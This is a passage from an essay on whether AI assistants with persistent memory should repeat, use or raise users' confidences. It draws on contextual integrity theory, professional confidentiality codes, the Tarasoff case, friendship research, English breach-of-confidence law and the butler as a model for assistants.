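The two explanations fit different complaints. A user who asks "Why do you still have that?" is complaining about the flow of information, and Nissenbaum's theory can help her make the case. The theory adds little if she asks "Why bring that up now?", because that complaint is about tact. If a better moment or kinder wording would have solved the problem, the complaint is about tact rather than information flow. In the baby-shower case, she could reasonably make both complaints.

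An assistant can infer facts that nobody has told it. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then reveals that he was the first to confess to the priest. Neither remark identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both can work it out. Similarly, an assistant might infer a miscarriage from a January question about prenatal vitamins and a March question about returning a pram. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original information are enough to govern what others infer from it. They don't seem to be enough here, since a woman can be happy to discuss prams without wanting anyone to infer that she had a miscarriage. Taheri and colleagues recommend that an assistant show the user such inferences so that she can confirm, correct or discard them.

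### Objections to the theory

Critics call the theory conservative because it favours established norms. Nissenbaum partly agrees. She treats a breach as a warning that calls for a closer look, which may end in approval of the breach. A related criticism is that norms often become established because they suit powerful people. She replies that her second step is as likely as anything to expose such norms, but she offers this as a hope and does not argue for it at length.

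Others doubt that the second step leads to any definite answer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 article by University of Iowa law professor Diamantis, quotes two of them. Michael Birnhack wrote that the procedure looks neutral but calls for value judgements at many stages, so the result depends on "the eyes of the beholder". James Rule argued that conscientious analysts could apply it to the same facts and disagree.

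The toast supports their objection. One analyst might approve of the reminder, believing that an assistant exists to help people as personally as possible, while another might disapprove, believing that it exists to do what people ask. Nissenbaum would decide between them by looking to the purpose of the context. This works fairly well for medicine and voting, but she admits that it is harder in newer settings such as web search, where people first have to work out what the context is. The five parameters are still useful there, because the analysts can use them to see that they agree about who told whom and disagree about what assistants are for.

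Alexandra Prégent went further in a 2025 article, arguing that people should not use contextual integrity to evaluate socially disruptive technology at all. One of her concerns, which Diamantis shares, is that the theory is ambiguous enough for an ill-intentioned person to manipulate the result. Disruptive technology makes this worse because there may be no settled norm to compare it with. A provider can compare an assistant to a doctor, a secretary, a friend or a library, each of which brings different norms, and choose the comparison that suits it. Ibo van de Poel raised a different problem in 2022. A technology can reinforce injustice without breaking any established norm, in which case the first step would not detect the injustice.

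Nissenbaum had addressed part of this in 2019. She acknowledged that many new practices have no obvious predecessor, and suggested that an evaluator can describe the flow using the five parameters and then go straight to assessing interests, values and purposes. This makes the theory usable for assistants and partly answers van de Poel's worry. But it gives up the comparison with settled norms, so the verdict rests entirely on the judgements that Birnhack and Rule distrust.

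Diamantis asks what would happen if courts adopted the theory as law. He imagines a fair-minded judge hearing a dispute between a company and a person whose data it has used, and predicts that companies would gradually win. His reasons are roughly these:

1. The judge has to weigh values such as freedom, efficiency, security and democracy, and the theory does not rank them.
2. The two sides will describe the context differently, and nothing in the theory requires the judge to prefer the individual's description.
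3. Vague and complicated standards favour whoever can afford better lawyers and experts.
4. A company that loses can change the practice slightly and try again. If it wins, people get used to the practice, and it becomes the norm against which judges measure the next one.

Diamantis illustrates the second point with Google. Supporters of the theory have compared its search engine to a public library, which should keep its readers' searches confidential. But Diamantis had to show his driving licence when he took his son to get a library card. If the comparison holds, Google could demand identification before anyone searches.

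The fourth point applies closely to persistent memory. People were used to assistants that forgot, but OpenAI has extended ChatGPT's memory in stages since 2024. If users come to expect an assistant to remember everything, the established norm will favour memory, even if they never had a real choice. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University described a more deliberate version, which he called "context gaming", in which companies use misleading design to shape users' expectations. He recommended combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the legal principle that organisations should collect only the data they need for a stated purpose.

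In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum conceded that the theory seemed to offer no protection against gradual change, and hoped that social contexts would prove robust enough to resist it. Diamantis allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available, given how badly consent has worked when few people read the terms they accept. He suggests that courts might give priority to one party's view of the context, such as the view of the person the data is about, though this would mean giving up a defining feature of the theory.

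He is predicting how litigation would go, and does not rely on a record of courts applying the theory. His argument is also much stronger against contextual integrity as a legal rule than as a way of thinking about discretion, because a user who wonders whether her assistant should have kept quiet does not have to persuade a judge or outspend a provider's lawyers.

### What tests of language models leave out

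Computer scientists have taken up the theory to test whether language models handle personal information properly. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine such studies and found that most had borrowed its vocabulary without much of its substance. They checked each study against four basic claims of the theory:

- **Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.** Only one study worked with this idea. The others treated privacy as sharing as little as possible, hiding sensitive data or obeying regulations.
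- **Appropriate flows follow the norms of a social context.** None of the studies met this requirement. They used laws, company policies or people's stated preferences in place of norms. It may be legal to photograph a stranger on a train, for example, but doing so can still violate her privacy.
- **A flow has five parameters.** Seven studies specified all five.
- **Norms themselves need moral evaluation.** None of the studies carried out Nissenbaum's second step or even mentioned her procedure for it.

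A language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question or lists the options in a different order, and none of the nine studies checked for both.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss this work. An assistant that shares less with strangers is useful even if its designers have misunderstood Nissenbaum. Their fourth requirement is also hard for a benchmark to meet, since philosophers and judges cannot agree on how to meet it. But using a narrower idea of privacy causes practical problems. An assistant that reminded the user of her miscarriage while she was writing the toast would still get full marks on a test that counts only leaks to third parties.

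## What doctors, therapists, lawyers and confessors may repeat, use and raise

The professional codes of doctors, therapists, lawyers and priests also focus on disclosure. They set out in detail when these professionals may pass on what people confide in them. They contain fewer rules about using a confidence without revealing it, and hardly any about raising it again with the person who confided it.

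Suppose the woman who had the miscarriage also told her doctor, her therapist, her priest, and a lawyer helping her because her employer had docked her pay for the days she missed. The table shows what each may do with that information under the main American, British and Catholic rules, or by custom where no written rule exists.

| Profession | Telling others | Using it without telling anyone | Raising it again with her |
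|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | With consent, for her care, where the law requires it, or to prevent serious harm | Yes, for her care, but not to exploit her | No specific rule; doctors raise what bears on her health |
| Therapist | With consent, or where the law requires it or allows it for a valid purpose | Yes, for her therapy, but not to exploit her | No specific rule; by custom, in sessions but not outside them |
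| Lawyer | With consent, where her case requires it, or under listed exceptions | Yes, unless it disadvantages her | Yes, and the lawyer must do so if she needs the information to make a decision |
| Confessor | Never | Never to her detriment | Outside confession, only with her explicit permission |

### Telling other people

In the United States, the American Medical Association's *3.2.1 Confidentiality* (2022) generally lets patients decide who receives their health information. Doctors may share it without specific consent to provide care or run the health service, when the law requires it, and in some cases of serious danger. Even then, they should share only what is necessary and tell the patient when feasible. A doctor who refers the woman for a scan can tell the radiographer about the miscarriage, but has no reason to mention that her marriage is in trouble.

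British doctors follow the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* (2017), last updated in December 2024. It defines disclosure more broadly than most people would, and includes a nurse opening the file of a patient under the same team's care. Doctors also have to consider who else might hear them. Medical Protection's *New GMC Confidentiality guidance* mentions conversations at the reception desk and messages left on answerphones.

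Psychologists in the United States work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002), whose latest amendment took effect in 2017. They may discuss confidential information only for appropriate scientific or professional purposes, and only with people clearly concerned with the matter. A psychologist who consults a colleague must leave out anything that could identify the client, unless the client has agreed or disclosure is unavoidable.

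The American Psychological Association has been revising this code. According to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), a draft drew more than 2,650 comments, and in August 2025 a task force was still reviewing them and revising the text. The association's December 2024 draft asks psychologists who help create or use conversational AI to make reasonable efforts to ensure that it follows the code's core principles, which are ideals the association does not enforce.

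Lawyers have a wider duty of confidentiality than most people realise. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which each state adapts, covers all information relating to a client's case, whether or not it was ever secret. In *Mum's the Word*, an article for the North Carolina State Bar, Lever (2012) points out that the rule has no exception for facts that are generally known, and that the duty continues after the client has left. Read literally, the rule would stop a lawyer from repeating what a newspaper has already printed about her client. Lever thinks common sense avoids this result, because nobody can "reveal" what everyone has already heard. Massachusetts and Wyoming dealt with the problem by limiting their rules to confidential information.

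The Catholic rule is the strictest. Canon 983 of the Code of Canon Law (IntraText copy) forbids a confessor to betray a penitent in any way and for any reason. Interpreters and anyone who overhears a confession must also keep it secret. According to the Catholic News Service's *Why Church law forbids violating seal of confession* (2018), a priest who directly reveals a confession incurs automatic excommunication, and the duty continues after the penitent's death.

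### Using a confidence without revealing it

A professional can betray someone by using what they said, even without repeating it. The American Bar Association's standard example is a lawyer whose client plans to buy and develop several parcels of land. The lawyer would betray the client if she used what he told her to buy one of the parcels before he could, or to advise another client to buy it, even if she never revealed his plan.

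Model Rule 1.8(b) forbids lawyers from using a current client's information to the client's disadvantage without the client's informed consent. Lever explains that lawyers may therefore use it when the client loses nothing. For example, a lawyer who learns while working for one importer how a government agency interprets a trade law may use that knowledge to help another importer. A lawyer may even use information against a former client if it has become generally known, but still may not disclose it.

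The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.6* is stricter than the current Model Rules because it also forbids lawyers to use a client's confidences or secrets for their own advantage or a third person's. Suppose a client confides to his lawyer that he will open a factory in a small town, and she buys the café across the road. The purchase may not harm him, so the Model Rules would probably allow it, but the D.C. rule would not. An older American Bar Association text, *EC 4-5*, was also stricter, telling lawyers not to use client information for their own purposes without consent after full disclosure.

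Both tests can be applied to an assistant that silently used its knowledge of the miscarriage to leave a joke out of the baby-shower toast. Under the Model Rules' test, it matters whether leaving out the joke made the user worse off, and under the Washington test, it also matters whether anyone else gained from it.

Canon 984 makes a similar distinction for priests. A confessor may not use what he learned in confession to the penitent's detriment, even when there is no danger of revealing it. *The seal of confession* (2011), a post on a Catholic blog, gives the example of a priest who learns in confession that someone is rich and then pesters him for a contribution to a building project. Being rich is not a sin, so the priest has not broken the seal, but the canon still forbids what he did. The canon also forbids anyone in authority to use knowledge of sins he heard in confession when governing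 the Church. For example, a bishop who hears in confession that a priest drinks may not take it into account when choosing the priest's next parish.

The Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching, is stricter than canon 984. The paragraph that uCatholic reproduces says the priest "can make no use" of what he learns in confession about penitents' lives. Canon 984 would let a priest be gentler with a parishioner because of something she had confessed, since this does her no harm, but the Catechism's wording seems to forbid it.

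Doctors and therapists have to use what they know about patients to treat them. Their codes limit use mainly by forbidding exploitation. The American Medical Association's *AMA code of medical ethics chapter 9* calls a romance with a former patient unethical if the doctor exploits trust, knowledge, emotions or influence from the earlier relationship. A doctor who courts a former patient after her divorce by exploiting fears she described during appointments breaks this rule even if he never repeats them to anyone.

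The American Psychological Association's code also forbids exploitation. Unlike the other codes, it requires psychologists to discuss the foreseeable uses of information with clients, normally at the start of the relationship. Clients who have had this conversation know roughly how the therapist will use what they say, even if they do not notice each time it happens.

### Bringing it up again with the person

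Most of these rules do not apply when a professional is talking to the person who confided in them. The General Medical Council defines disclosure as passing information about a patient "to anyone other than the patient", so a doctor who reminds a woman of her miscarriage discloses nothing, even if he does it at a bad moment. He still has a general duty to be considerate, but the guidance on confidentiality does not help him decide whether to mention the miscarriage.

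The American Medical Association's *3.1.1 Privacy in Health Care* (2024) takes a broader view of the privacy doctors should protect, including patients' personal space, choices and relationships with family as well as their data. A doctor who kept asking about a patient's marriage for no medical reason would arguably intrude on her privacy even if he never told anyone her answers. But this general principle about intrusion does not establish when he may bring up something she volunteered last year.

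The psychologists' code allows them to discuss confidential information only for appropriate purposes. A therapist who asks a client at a party about her divorce has no professional purpose. However, the code does not apply to psychologists' purely private conduct, and a chance meeting in a supermarket is near the boundary between private and professional conduct.

Many therapists tell new clients that if they meet in public, the therapist will wait for the client to say hello first. A greeting might prompt the client's companion to ask who the therapist is, and even a client who is alone may not want to think about therapy while shopping. If the client does say hello, the therapist says hello back but doesn't bring up their sessions. Because the therapist explained this beforehand, the client has no reason to mistake the silence for coldness.

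Inside the consulting room, by contrast, much of a therapist's work is returning to what a client said earlier, including things she would rather avoid. A therapist who never mentioned a client's miscarriage again, for fear of upsetting her, might be failing to treat her. The two may discuss it in a session on Tuesday but not outside the consulting room on Saturday, although nobody else learns anything on either day. This supports the idea that context matters even when the listener already knows the information.

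Outside the sacrament, a priest may not speak of a confession even to the penitent unless the penitent gives explicit permission, preferably without being asked. The canons do not spell out this rule, but Pope John Paul II stated it, and the Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican office that deals with matters of conscience, repeated his statement in 2019. The Catholic Times' *Priests are bound to secrecy by seal of confessional* quotes the statement.

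One priest explains on The Evangelization Station, a Catholic website, that when a parishioner asks whether he remembers a problem from confession, he answers "Please refresh my memory" or asks for permission to discuss it now. Most people would find this very stiff in a friend, but it lets the parishioner decide how much to bring into the new conversation, and the priest does not have to show what he remembers.

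Lawyers often have to raise painful matters, because Model Rule 1.4 requires them to explain a case well enough for the client to make informed decisions. If the other side in a divorce has found out about an affair, the client's lawyer has to talk to him about it, even if he has asked never to hear of it again. The comments to the rule do allow for something like tact, which professional codes rarely cover. They permit some delay when a client would be likely to react imprudently. For example, a lawyer might withhold a psychiatric diagnosis if the examining psychiatrist advises that learning it would harm the client.

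### What happened when doctors raised patients' weight

Doctors often worry about raising a sensitive subject with a patient who came about something else. Aveyard and colleagues tested how patients react to this in *Screening and brief intervention for obesity in primary care*, a randomised trial published in the Lancet in 2016.

The researchers screened 8,403 patients who were seeing one of 137 family doctors in England. Of these, 2,728 had obesity, and 2,256 of them agreed to take part. The researchers enrolled the 1,882 who met all the trial's conditions. At the end of the appointment, the doctor spent about 30 seconds on the patient's weight. In one group, doctors offered to refer patients to a weight management programme of 12 weekly one-hour sessions, and made sure that those who accepted booked a place. In the other, doctors only advised patients that losing weight would benefit their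 health.

Of the 1,882 patients, 1,530 (81%) thought the conversation was appropriate and helpful, and only four (about 0.2%) thought it was inappropriate and unhelpful. After a year, patients who received the offer had lost an average of 2.43 kg, compared with 1.04 kg for those who received only advice.

These results suggest that professionals can be too cautious. A doctor who mentions weight only if the patient does first may spare very few people offence, while many others miss help they would have welcomed.

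The trial does not show that patients prefer to have their weight mentioned, because doctors raised it in both groups. About one in six of the patients with obesity declined to take part, and they may have included those who would have minded most. Raising a patient's weight also differs from raising a miscarriage that she mentioned months ago while asking about something else, because weight is visible and a doctor's interest in it needs little explanation.

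The doctors also probably made the subject easier to accept by dealing with the patient's own concern first, being brief and, in one group, offering practical help. An assistant that opened a reply about holiday plans with a remark about the user's weight would be doing something quite different, even if its remark were as medically sound as the doctors'.

### When confidentiality gives way

Most professions allow some disclosure to prevent serious harm, but they disagree about whether disclosure is optional or required. The American Medical Association allows doctors to inform someone who can reduce the danger if a patient has a reasonable probability of seriously harming himself or inflicting serious physical harm on identifiable people. In its more demanding 2006 wording, the association said doctors should take reasonable precautions to protect the intended victim.

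Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6*, lawyers may reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. They may also reveal it to defend themselves in a dispute with the client, so the exceptions protect lawyers as well as the public. The North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) makes disclosure mandatory when it is needed to prevent death or serious injury. A priest may not break the seal of confession even to stop an imminent crime.

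The present duty of American therapists stems largely from a murder in California. In 1968 Prosenjit Poddar, an Indian graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk-dancing classes. She kissed him on New Year's Eve, and he took this to mean they were in a serious relationship. She told him she wasn't interested, and he became depressed. While she was in Brazil the following summer, he began seeing Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital.

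In August 1969 Poddar told Moore that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. Moore decided, with the agreement of two psychiatrists, that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and wrote to the campus police asking for help. The police detained Poddar, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from the woman. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered that the copies and Moore's notes be destroyed, and told staff to take no further steps to commit Poddar.

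Poddar did not go back to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and on 27 October, after her return, he went to her home and killed her.

Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists could have a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. It reheard the case and replaced this with a broader duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality, but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It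 found that the police had no such duty.

People often describe the ruling as stricter than it was. Many call the duty it set out a "duty to warn", although a warning is only one way to meet it. The court decided only that the parents could sue the therapists on this ground. The case had not yet gone to trial, and the two sides later settled. The American Medical Association's 2006 report on confidentiality wrongly states that the court found the psychologist negligent.

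Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that the duty would make violence more likely. He thought people who needed treatment would stay away if they knew a therapist might report them. Those who came would hold back the thoughts that most needed treating, and patients would lose the trust that makes therapy work. He also pointed out that therapists are poor at predicting violence, so those who feared a lawsuit would warn about, or commit, many patients who would never have hurt anyone.

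The economist Griffin Edwards tested part of this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). He compared changes in homicide rates across American states, which had adopted different versions of the duty at different times. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn, though meant to save people like Tarasoff, raised homicides by 5%.

That would be a remarkably large effect, given how few killers discuss their plans with a therapist. Edwards allowed for lasting differences between states, but something else may have changed in the states that adopted strict laws. His data also cannot show whether patients said less or therapists turned away people who seemed dangerous. His study is a good reason to take Clark's worry seriously, but it does not settle the dispute.

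Poddar's therapist lost him as a patient by breaking confidentiality, but did not disclose enough to protect the victim. A partial disclosure like this can be worse than either keeping the secret or warning the victim. AI providers face a similar choice when a user types a threat.

The psychologists' code requires psychologists to tell clients about the limits of confidentiality at the start. This is fairer to clients because, knowing this, they can decide what to say. But it may lead a dangerous client to keep quiet about what the therapist most needs to hear.

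### Why professionals keep confidences

The professions defend confidentiality mainly by pointing to its effects. Their three main reasons each depend on facts that one could also check for an AI assistant.

People who fear exposure may hold back what a professional needs to know, as Nissenbaum argued about medicine. The General Medical Council gives the same reason for confidentiality. A comment to the American confidentiality rule for lawyers, quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, extends this reasoning to embarrassing or legally damaging facts.

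Researchers could test this on an assistant by telling some users that it will keep or repeat what they type, telling others that it will not, and comparing how much each group reveals. They would also need to check whether the users who revealed less got worse answers. The same experiment could test whether users also hold back when they expect reminders.

A patient often cannot get treatment without revealing things that give the doctor power over her, and she cannot easily check what the doctor does with them. This dependence is why the codes forbid exploitation as well as disclosure, and the American Bar Association treats misuse of a client's information as disloyalty for the same reason.

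The argument applies to an assistant to the extent that users have to reveal sensitive facts to get useful help, cannot see what happens to those facts, and would find it hard to go elsewhere. It applies more strongly if anyone who holds the information, including the provider, could gain by using it against users. A user who asks for a pancake recipe is hardly dependent on the assistant, but one who has spent months discussing her marriage with it may be.

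**Public trust.** One doctor's indiscretion can keep other doctors' patients away, which may harm people outside the doctor-patient relationship. The preamble in the American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* argues that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, when they know their conversations will stay private.

Researchers could check whether reports of a leak by an AI assistant lead other users to stop asking assistants about sensitive subjects, and what those users do instead. The public may lose little if they phone a nurse, but if they ask nobody, an infection may go untreated and spread. The results could differ between countries, because some people have no nurse they can phone.

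The codes assert these effects but offer little evidence for them. The lawyers' comment, for example, cites lawyers' experience that almost all clients follow the advice they receive. That experience comes from clients who stayed, not from people who were too worried to consult a lawyer.

The Vatican (2019) rejects any comparison between the seal of confession and the professional secrecy of doctors and lawyers, because the penitent speaks to God rather than to the priest as a man. The Catholic Church would therefore keep the seal even if a study showed that penitents were just as candid without it. The Church's reason depends on what the sacrament is, so no experiment with users could show that that reason applies to an assistant.

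## What friends and household staff may repeat and raise

Friends have no professional body to write rules for them, so researchers have to ask people what they expect of a friend. The British psychologists Michael Argyle and Monika Henderson did this in their 1984 work on friendship, which compared Britain, Italy, Hong Kong and Japan. In 1985, with Adrian Furnham, they published ratings of 33 possible rules for 22 kinds of relationship, including those between spouses and between neighbours. People endorsed only a few rules for almost all of these relationships, and two of them were respecting the other person's privacy and keeping confidences.

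Lapham's Quarterly's *Friend Commandments* ranks friendship rules worded much like Argyle and Henderson's. Lower scores appear to mean stronger agreement. Volunteering help in time of need ranks first, with a mean score of 1.4. Respecting a friend's privacy is third (1.6) and not discussing what he said in confidence is fourth (1.9), ahead of standing up for him in his absence (2.2) and being emotionally supportive (2.3).

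The two rules about discretion are not among the six that Argyle and Henderson considered essential to a stable friendship. *Robin Dunbar on Friendship*, a post on the blog Assistant Village Idiot (2026), quotes the psychologist Robin Dunbar, who lists the six as standing up for a friend in his absence, sharing important news, giving emotional support, trusting and confiding in each other, volunteering help, and trying to make him happy. Perhaps discretion is missing because people expect it in most relationships, including from neighbours who aren't friends.

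Confiding, however, is on both lists, and it is in tension with respect for privacy. A man who never asks about his friend's failing marriage respects her privacy, but she may wonder whether he cares. Doctors have less of this difficulty because their role defines which questions they should ask.

According to Macmillan's *Following Friendship Rules*, a textbook extract, people around the world say that somebody broke the rules in their failed friendships. These accounts come from one side of a quarrel, and as Assistant Village Idiot remarks, knowing that the other person broke three rules can keep us from noticing the one we broke. The ratings also don't show how to apply a rule. Almost everyone agrees that friends should respect each other's privacy, but a man can agree and still not know whether to ask a friend how she is feeling three months after her miscarriage.

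### How two people come to share a secret

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio has a theory of how people settle such details, called communication privacy management. She set it out in a 2002 book, and Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, reviewed the research that followed. The theory starts from people's belief that they own their private information and have a right to control it. When someone confides in a friend, he becomes a co-owner and takes on some responsibility for what happens to it. The two then need rules, which Petronio divides into three kinds. Suppose the woman in the baby-shower case had told a friend about her miscarriage:

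- Linkage rules settle who else may know. She might let him tell his wife, but nobody at her office.
- Permeability rules settle how much they may know. His wife could learn about the miscarriage, but not that the woman had been unsure about having a child.
- Control rules settle how far he may use his own judgement. She might trust him to warn a colleague who was about to ask her to organise the shower.

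People state some of these rules openly, with phrases such as "don't tell anybody but", and leave the rest for the hearer to guess. They also learn rules from their society. Petronio and Child describe a study by Bute, Brann and Hernandez of why people find miscarriage hard to discuss even though it is common. Rules such as "keep it behind closed doors" shaped how participants thought they should talk about it. A friend who has absorbed the same rule may stay silent out of respect while the woman hopes he will ask.

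Petronio uses the term "turbulence" for what happens when the two people misunderstand the rules or one of them breaks a rule. The friend might quietly tell the host about the miscarriage so that nobody asks the woman to give a toast. He thinks he is being kind, but she is furious that the host knows. In research by Aloia that Petronio and Child cite, people reported more anger, fear and sadness when more people had received their private information. Sometimes the owner of the information sets stricter rules afterward.

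People also take precautions against disclosure. Campbell-Salome studied young women in the United States who were on their parents' health insurance and feared that their parents would learn about stigmatised treatment. Some delayed care, lied, or paid out of their own pockets for services that the insurance covered. The women understood that their parents, as policy holders, had a claim to some of the information, but they still wanted to control it.

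Someone who is told a secret may not have wanted to hear it. A First Look, a site that accompanies a communication textbook, calls such a person a reluctant confidant. It also defines a confidentiality dilemma, in which a confidant has to break a confidence to protect the person who confided in him. If a friend says she is thinking of suicide and makes you promise not to tell anyone, you face this dilemma without a professional code to settle it.

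The language of ownership is useful for describing what people feel, but speakers and hearers disagree about who owns what is shared. The CPM Center, which promotes research on the theory, holds that people who disclose something expect to keep total control over it, while the hearer assumes co-ownership. Co-owners of a house would both have a say in selling it, but most confidants have no such say over what they are told, so "custodian" might be a better word for what the speaker wants them to be. Petronio and Child say that research is inconsistent on whether hearers follow the speaker's rules.

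All three kinds of rule concern third parties. Friends seem to need a fourth, about whether they may raise the subject again with the person who confided in them. Sometimes that person states the rule ("I just needed to say it once"), but more often the friend has to judge from her tone or from whether she ever returns to the subject herself.

How a person learned a fact also matters. Klitgaard and Fessler (2026), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology*, gave short stories to 425 people and ran a second study with 120. Participants' judgements about privacy depended on whether someone had acquired the information intentionally and on how far it then spread. Each factor had its own effect, and the two interacted. Participants also appeared to judge how harmful a disclosure might be by the new recipient's place in a shared social network. This fits everyday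 experience, since a friend who describes your divorce to a stranger on a train usually does you less harm than one who describes it to your sister-in-law. However, the stories were hypothetical, and all the participants were American.

### When English law enforces a private confidence

English courts can intervene when someone breaks a confidence, though most breaches between friends end in a quarrel. In *Argyll v Argyll* (1964), the Duchess of Argyll asked a court to stop her former husband and a Sunday newspaper, *The People*, from publishing intimate things she had told him during their marriage. The couple had divorced the year before because of her adultery.

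Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas granted the injunction. He held that spouses can owe each other a duty of confidence without a contract saying so, because such trust is part of marriage. He also held that the duty continues after a divorce, and that the Duchess's adultery did not cancel the Duke's duty to keep secret what she had told him earlier. She had published articles about the marriage, but the judge did not think this entitled the Duke to reveal far more intimate matters.

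In 1988, *Stephens v Avery* extended the protection to friends. Rosemary Stephens said she had told her friend Mrs Avery, in confidence, about her sexual relationship with another woman. Avery passed the story to the *Mail on Sunday*, which printed it. Avery and the newspaper asked the court to throw out Stephens's claim before trial, arguing partly that the law does not protect gossip about sex.

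Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson let the claim go ahead. That was all he had to decide, so he assumed that Stephens's account was true. He reasoned that a duty of confidence arises when the hearer accepts information on the understanding that she will keep it secret, even without a marriage or a professional relationship. He added that a fact does not stop being confidential merely because a second person knows it, since otherwise nobody could confide anything. He also rejected the argument that the relationship was too immoral to protect, because people no longer shared a moral code that clearly condemned it.

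The cases suggest that a private person can enforce a confidence if the information is neither trivial nor already widely known, the hearer knew or should have known it was confidential, and the hearer passes it on or uses it without permission. A strong public interest in disclosure can defeat the claim. Since *Campbell v MGN* in 2004, English courts have also protected private information that nobody confided, if the person it concerns could reasonably expect it to stay private.

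The Duke and Mrs Avery had both gone to a newspaper. Few people would sue a friend for repeating a secret at a dinner party. Neither case covers a friend who keeps a woman's secret from everyone else but raises it with her whenever they meet.

### Why forgetting can also hurt

A friend who avoided all these mistakes by forgetting whatever people told him would not be a good friend. Ray, Gomillion and colleagues proposed in *On Being Forgotten* (2019) that people treat what another person remembers about them as evidence of how much they matter to that person. We know that we remember important things better than unimportant ones, and we assume that others do too.

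In the first of four studies, 56 students at a British university kept a diary for two weeks near the start of the academic year. They recorded 461 times, about eight each, when someone had forgotten them or something about them. Nearly half involved personal details such as a name or a subject of study, and 122 involved an earlier conversation or event. One student's close friend described a party without remembering that the student had been there. In about 90% of cases the other person did not apologise.

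The students attributed about 77% of the incidents to circumstances or to the other person's general forgetfulness, and seldom to a lack of interest in them. But they still felt slightly less important to the person who forgot, averaging 3.73 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change. For the incidents they had excused, the average was still below 4, at 3.84. These effects are small, and the researchers had asked the students to look out for being forgotten, which may have made them more sensitive to it.

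The second study did not have this problem, because nobody told the 44 participants that it was about memory. Each exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner who posed as another participant but was working with the researchers. Afterwards, they swapped written accounts of the conversation. Some participants saw that their partner had remembered it well, while others saw that their partner had forgotten most of what they had said. The second group felt that the conversation had mattered less to their partner, and they liked their partner less than before.

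Participants whose partner remembered did not change their ratings significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result suggests that people expect to be remembered and notice mainly when they are forgotten.

The other two studies asked people to judge written scenes. In one, 325 participants read about someone who remembered or forgot an earlier conversation with a friend. About half of those who read that he remembered attributed it to the relationship, compared with 16% of those who read that he forgot and were given no reason. In the other, 286 people read about someone who remembered or forgot a friend's food preference. If he forgot, they rated the preference as much less important to him (2.96, compared with 4.58 if he remembered) and thought the two were less close. To the researchers' surprise, it made little difference whether the scene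 described casual or very close friends.

Ray and colleagues did not test painful or embarrassing facts. They suggest that people may not mind if others forget a trivial remark, and may prefer them to forget a blunder at the office party. It is harder to say which applies to a miscarriage. The woman might hate to hear it mentioned at work, but be hurt if a close friend asked a year later whether she had ever been pregnant. She wants the friend to remember it and to be careful about when he brings it up. He can show that he remembers without saying so, for instance by not asking her to hold a new baby.

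Rima Basu's *Importance of Forgetting* applies Aristotle's idea of balance to memory, arguing that forgetting too much and remembering too much can both be vices. Basu regards the limits of human memory as a help, partly because someone who remembers everything, including every unkind thing a friend said years ago, may find it harder to forgive.

If memory shows care because people remember what matters to them, it should show less care when remembering takes no effort. A politician who asks after a voter's sick mother seems thoughtful until the voter notices an aide prompting him. Keeping a list of friends' birthdays is less clear, since making the list takes some effort.

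### What butlers know and do not say

Household staff learn as much as close friends do, often without anyone confiding in them. A butler sees who visits, who sleeps in the spare room and how many bottles go out with the rubbish. Unlike friends, butlers have written codes, though these are much shorter than those of doctors or lawyers.

*The Professional Butler's Code of Ethics*, from the International Institute of Modern Butlers, requires a butler to put his employer's interest above his own and to keep all confidences about "employer and staff", so he must protect a housemaid's confidences too. The code also tells him to actively find out how his employer likes to be served. *Job Titles*, from the International Guild of Professional Butlers, describes the guild's butlers as "anticipatory, friendly not familiar" and "invisible and available".

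A good butler learns a great deal about his employer, acts on it without waiting for an order, and rarely mentions it. Suppose he notices that his employer, whose son died, sleeps badly around the anniversary every year. He might keep that week's diary light and serve breakfast later without saying why. A friend who did only this would seem cold, because friends also expect to talk. But the employer may be grateful that the butler doesn't oblige him to talk about it.

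An employer can usually accept it when his butler silently acts on something he has noticed, such as by serving breakfast later. The employer knows that noticing is the butler's job, and he can see the change and ask for breakfast at the usual time. It would be different if the butler decided his employer was too fragile for bad news and began hiding letters.

A butler must also be able to handle awkward situations with poise while preserving other people's dignity, according to the International Institute of Modern Butlers. In its example, a departing guest thanks the butler with a rough, unwanted hug, and the butler accepts the compliment with a quiet bow.

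Enforcement of the International Guild of Professional Butlers' *Code of Honor* is weak. Members who breach it may face disciplinary action, but people can work as butlers without joining the guild. An employer who feels betrayed is more likely to dismiss the butler, refuse to give a reference, or sue than to rely on the guild.

### The butler as a model for computers

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, proposed the butler as a model for AI assistants long before they had persistent memory. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, he wrote that the best metaphor he could think of for the way people deal with computers was "a well-trained English butler". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early forecasts about the internet, reproduces the passage. Negroponte's digital butler would answer the phone, recognise callers, interrupt its owner only when appropriate,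 and respect his habits. To do this, it would need to know its owner's tastes, inclinations and acquaintances. In another passage, the nearest doorknob says "Excuse me, Madam" when the butler decides that a call is worth taking.

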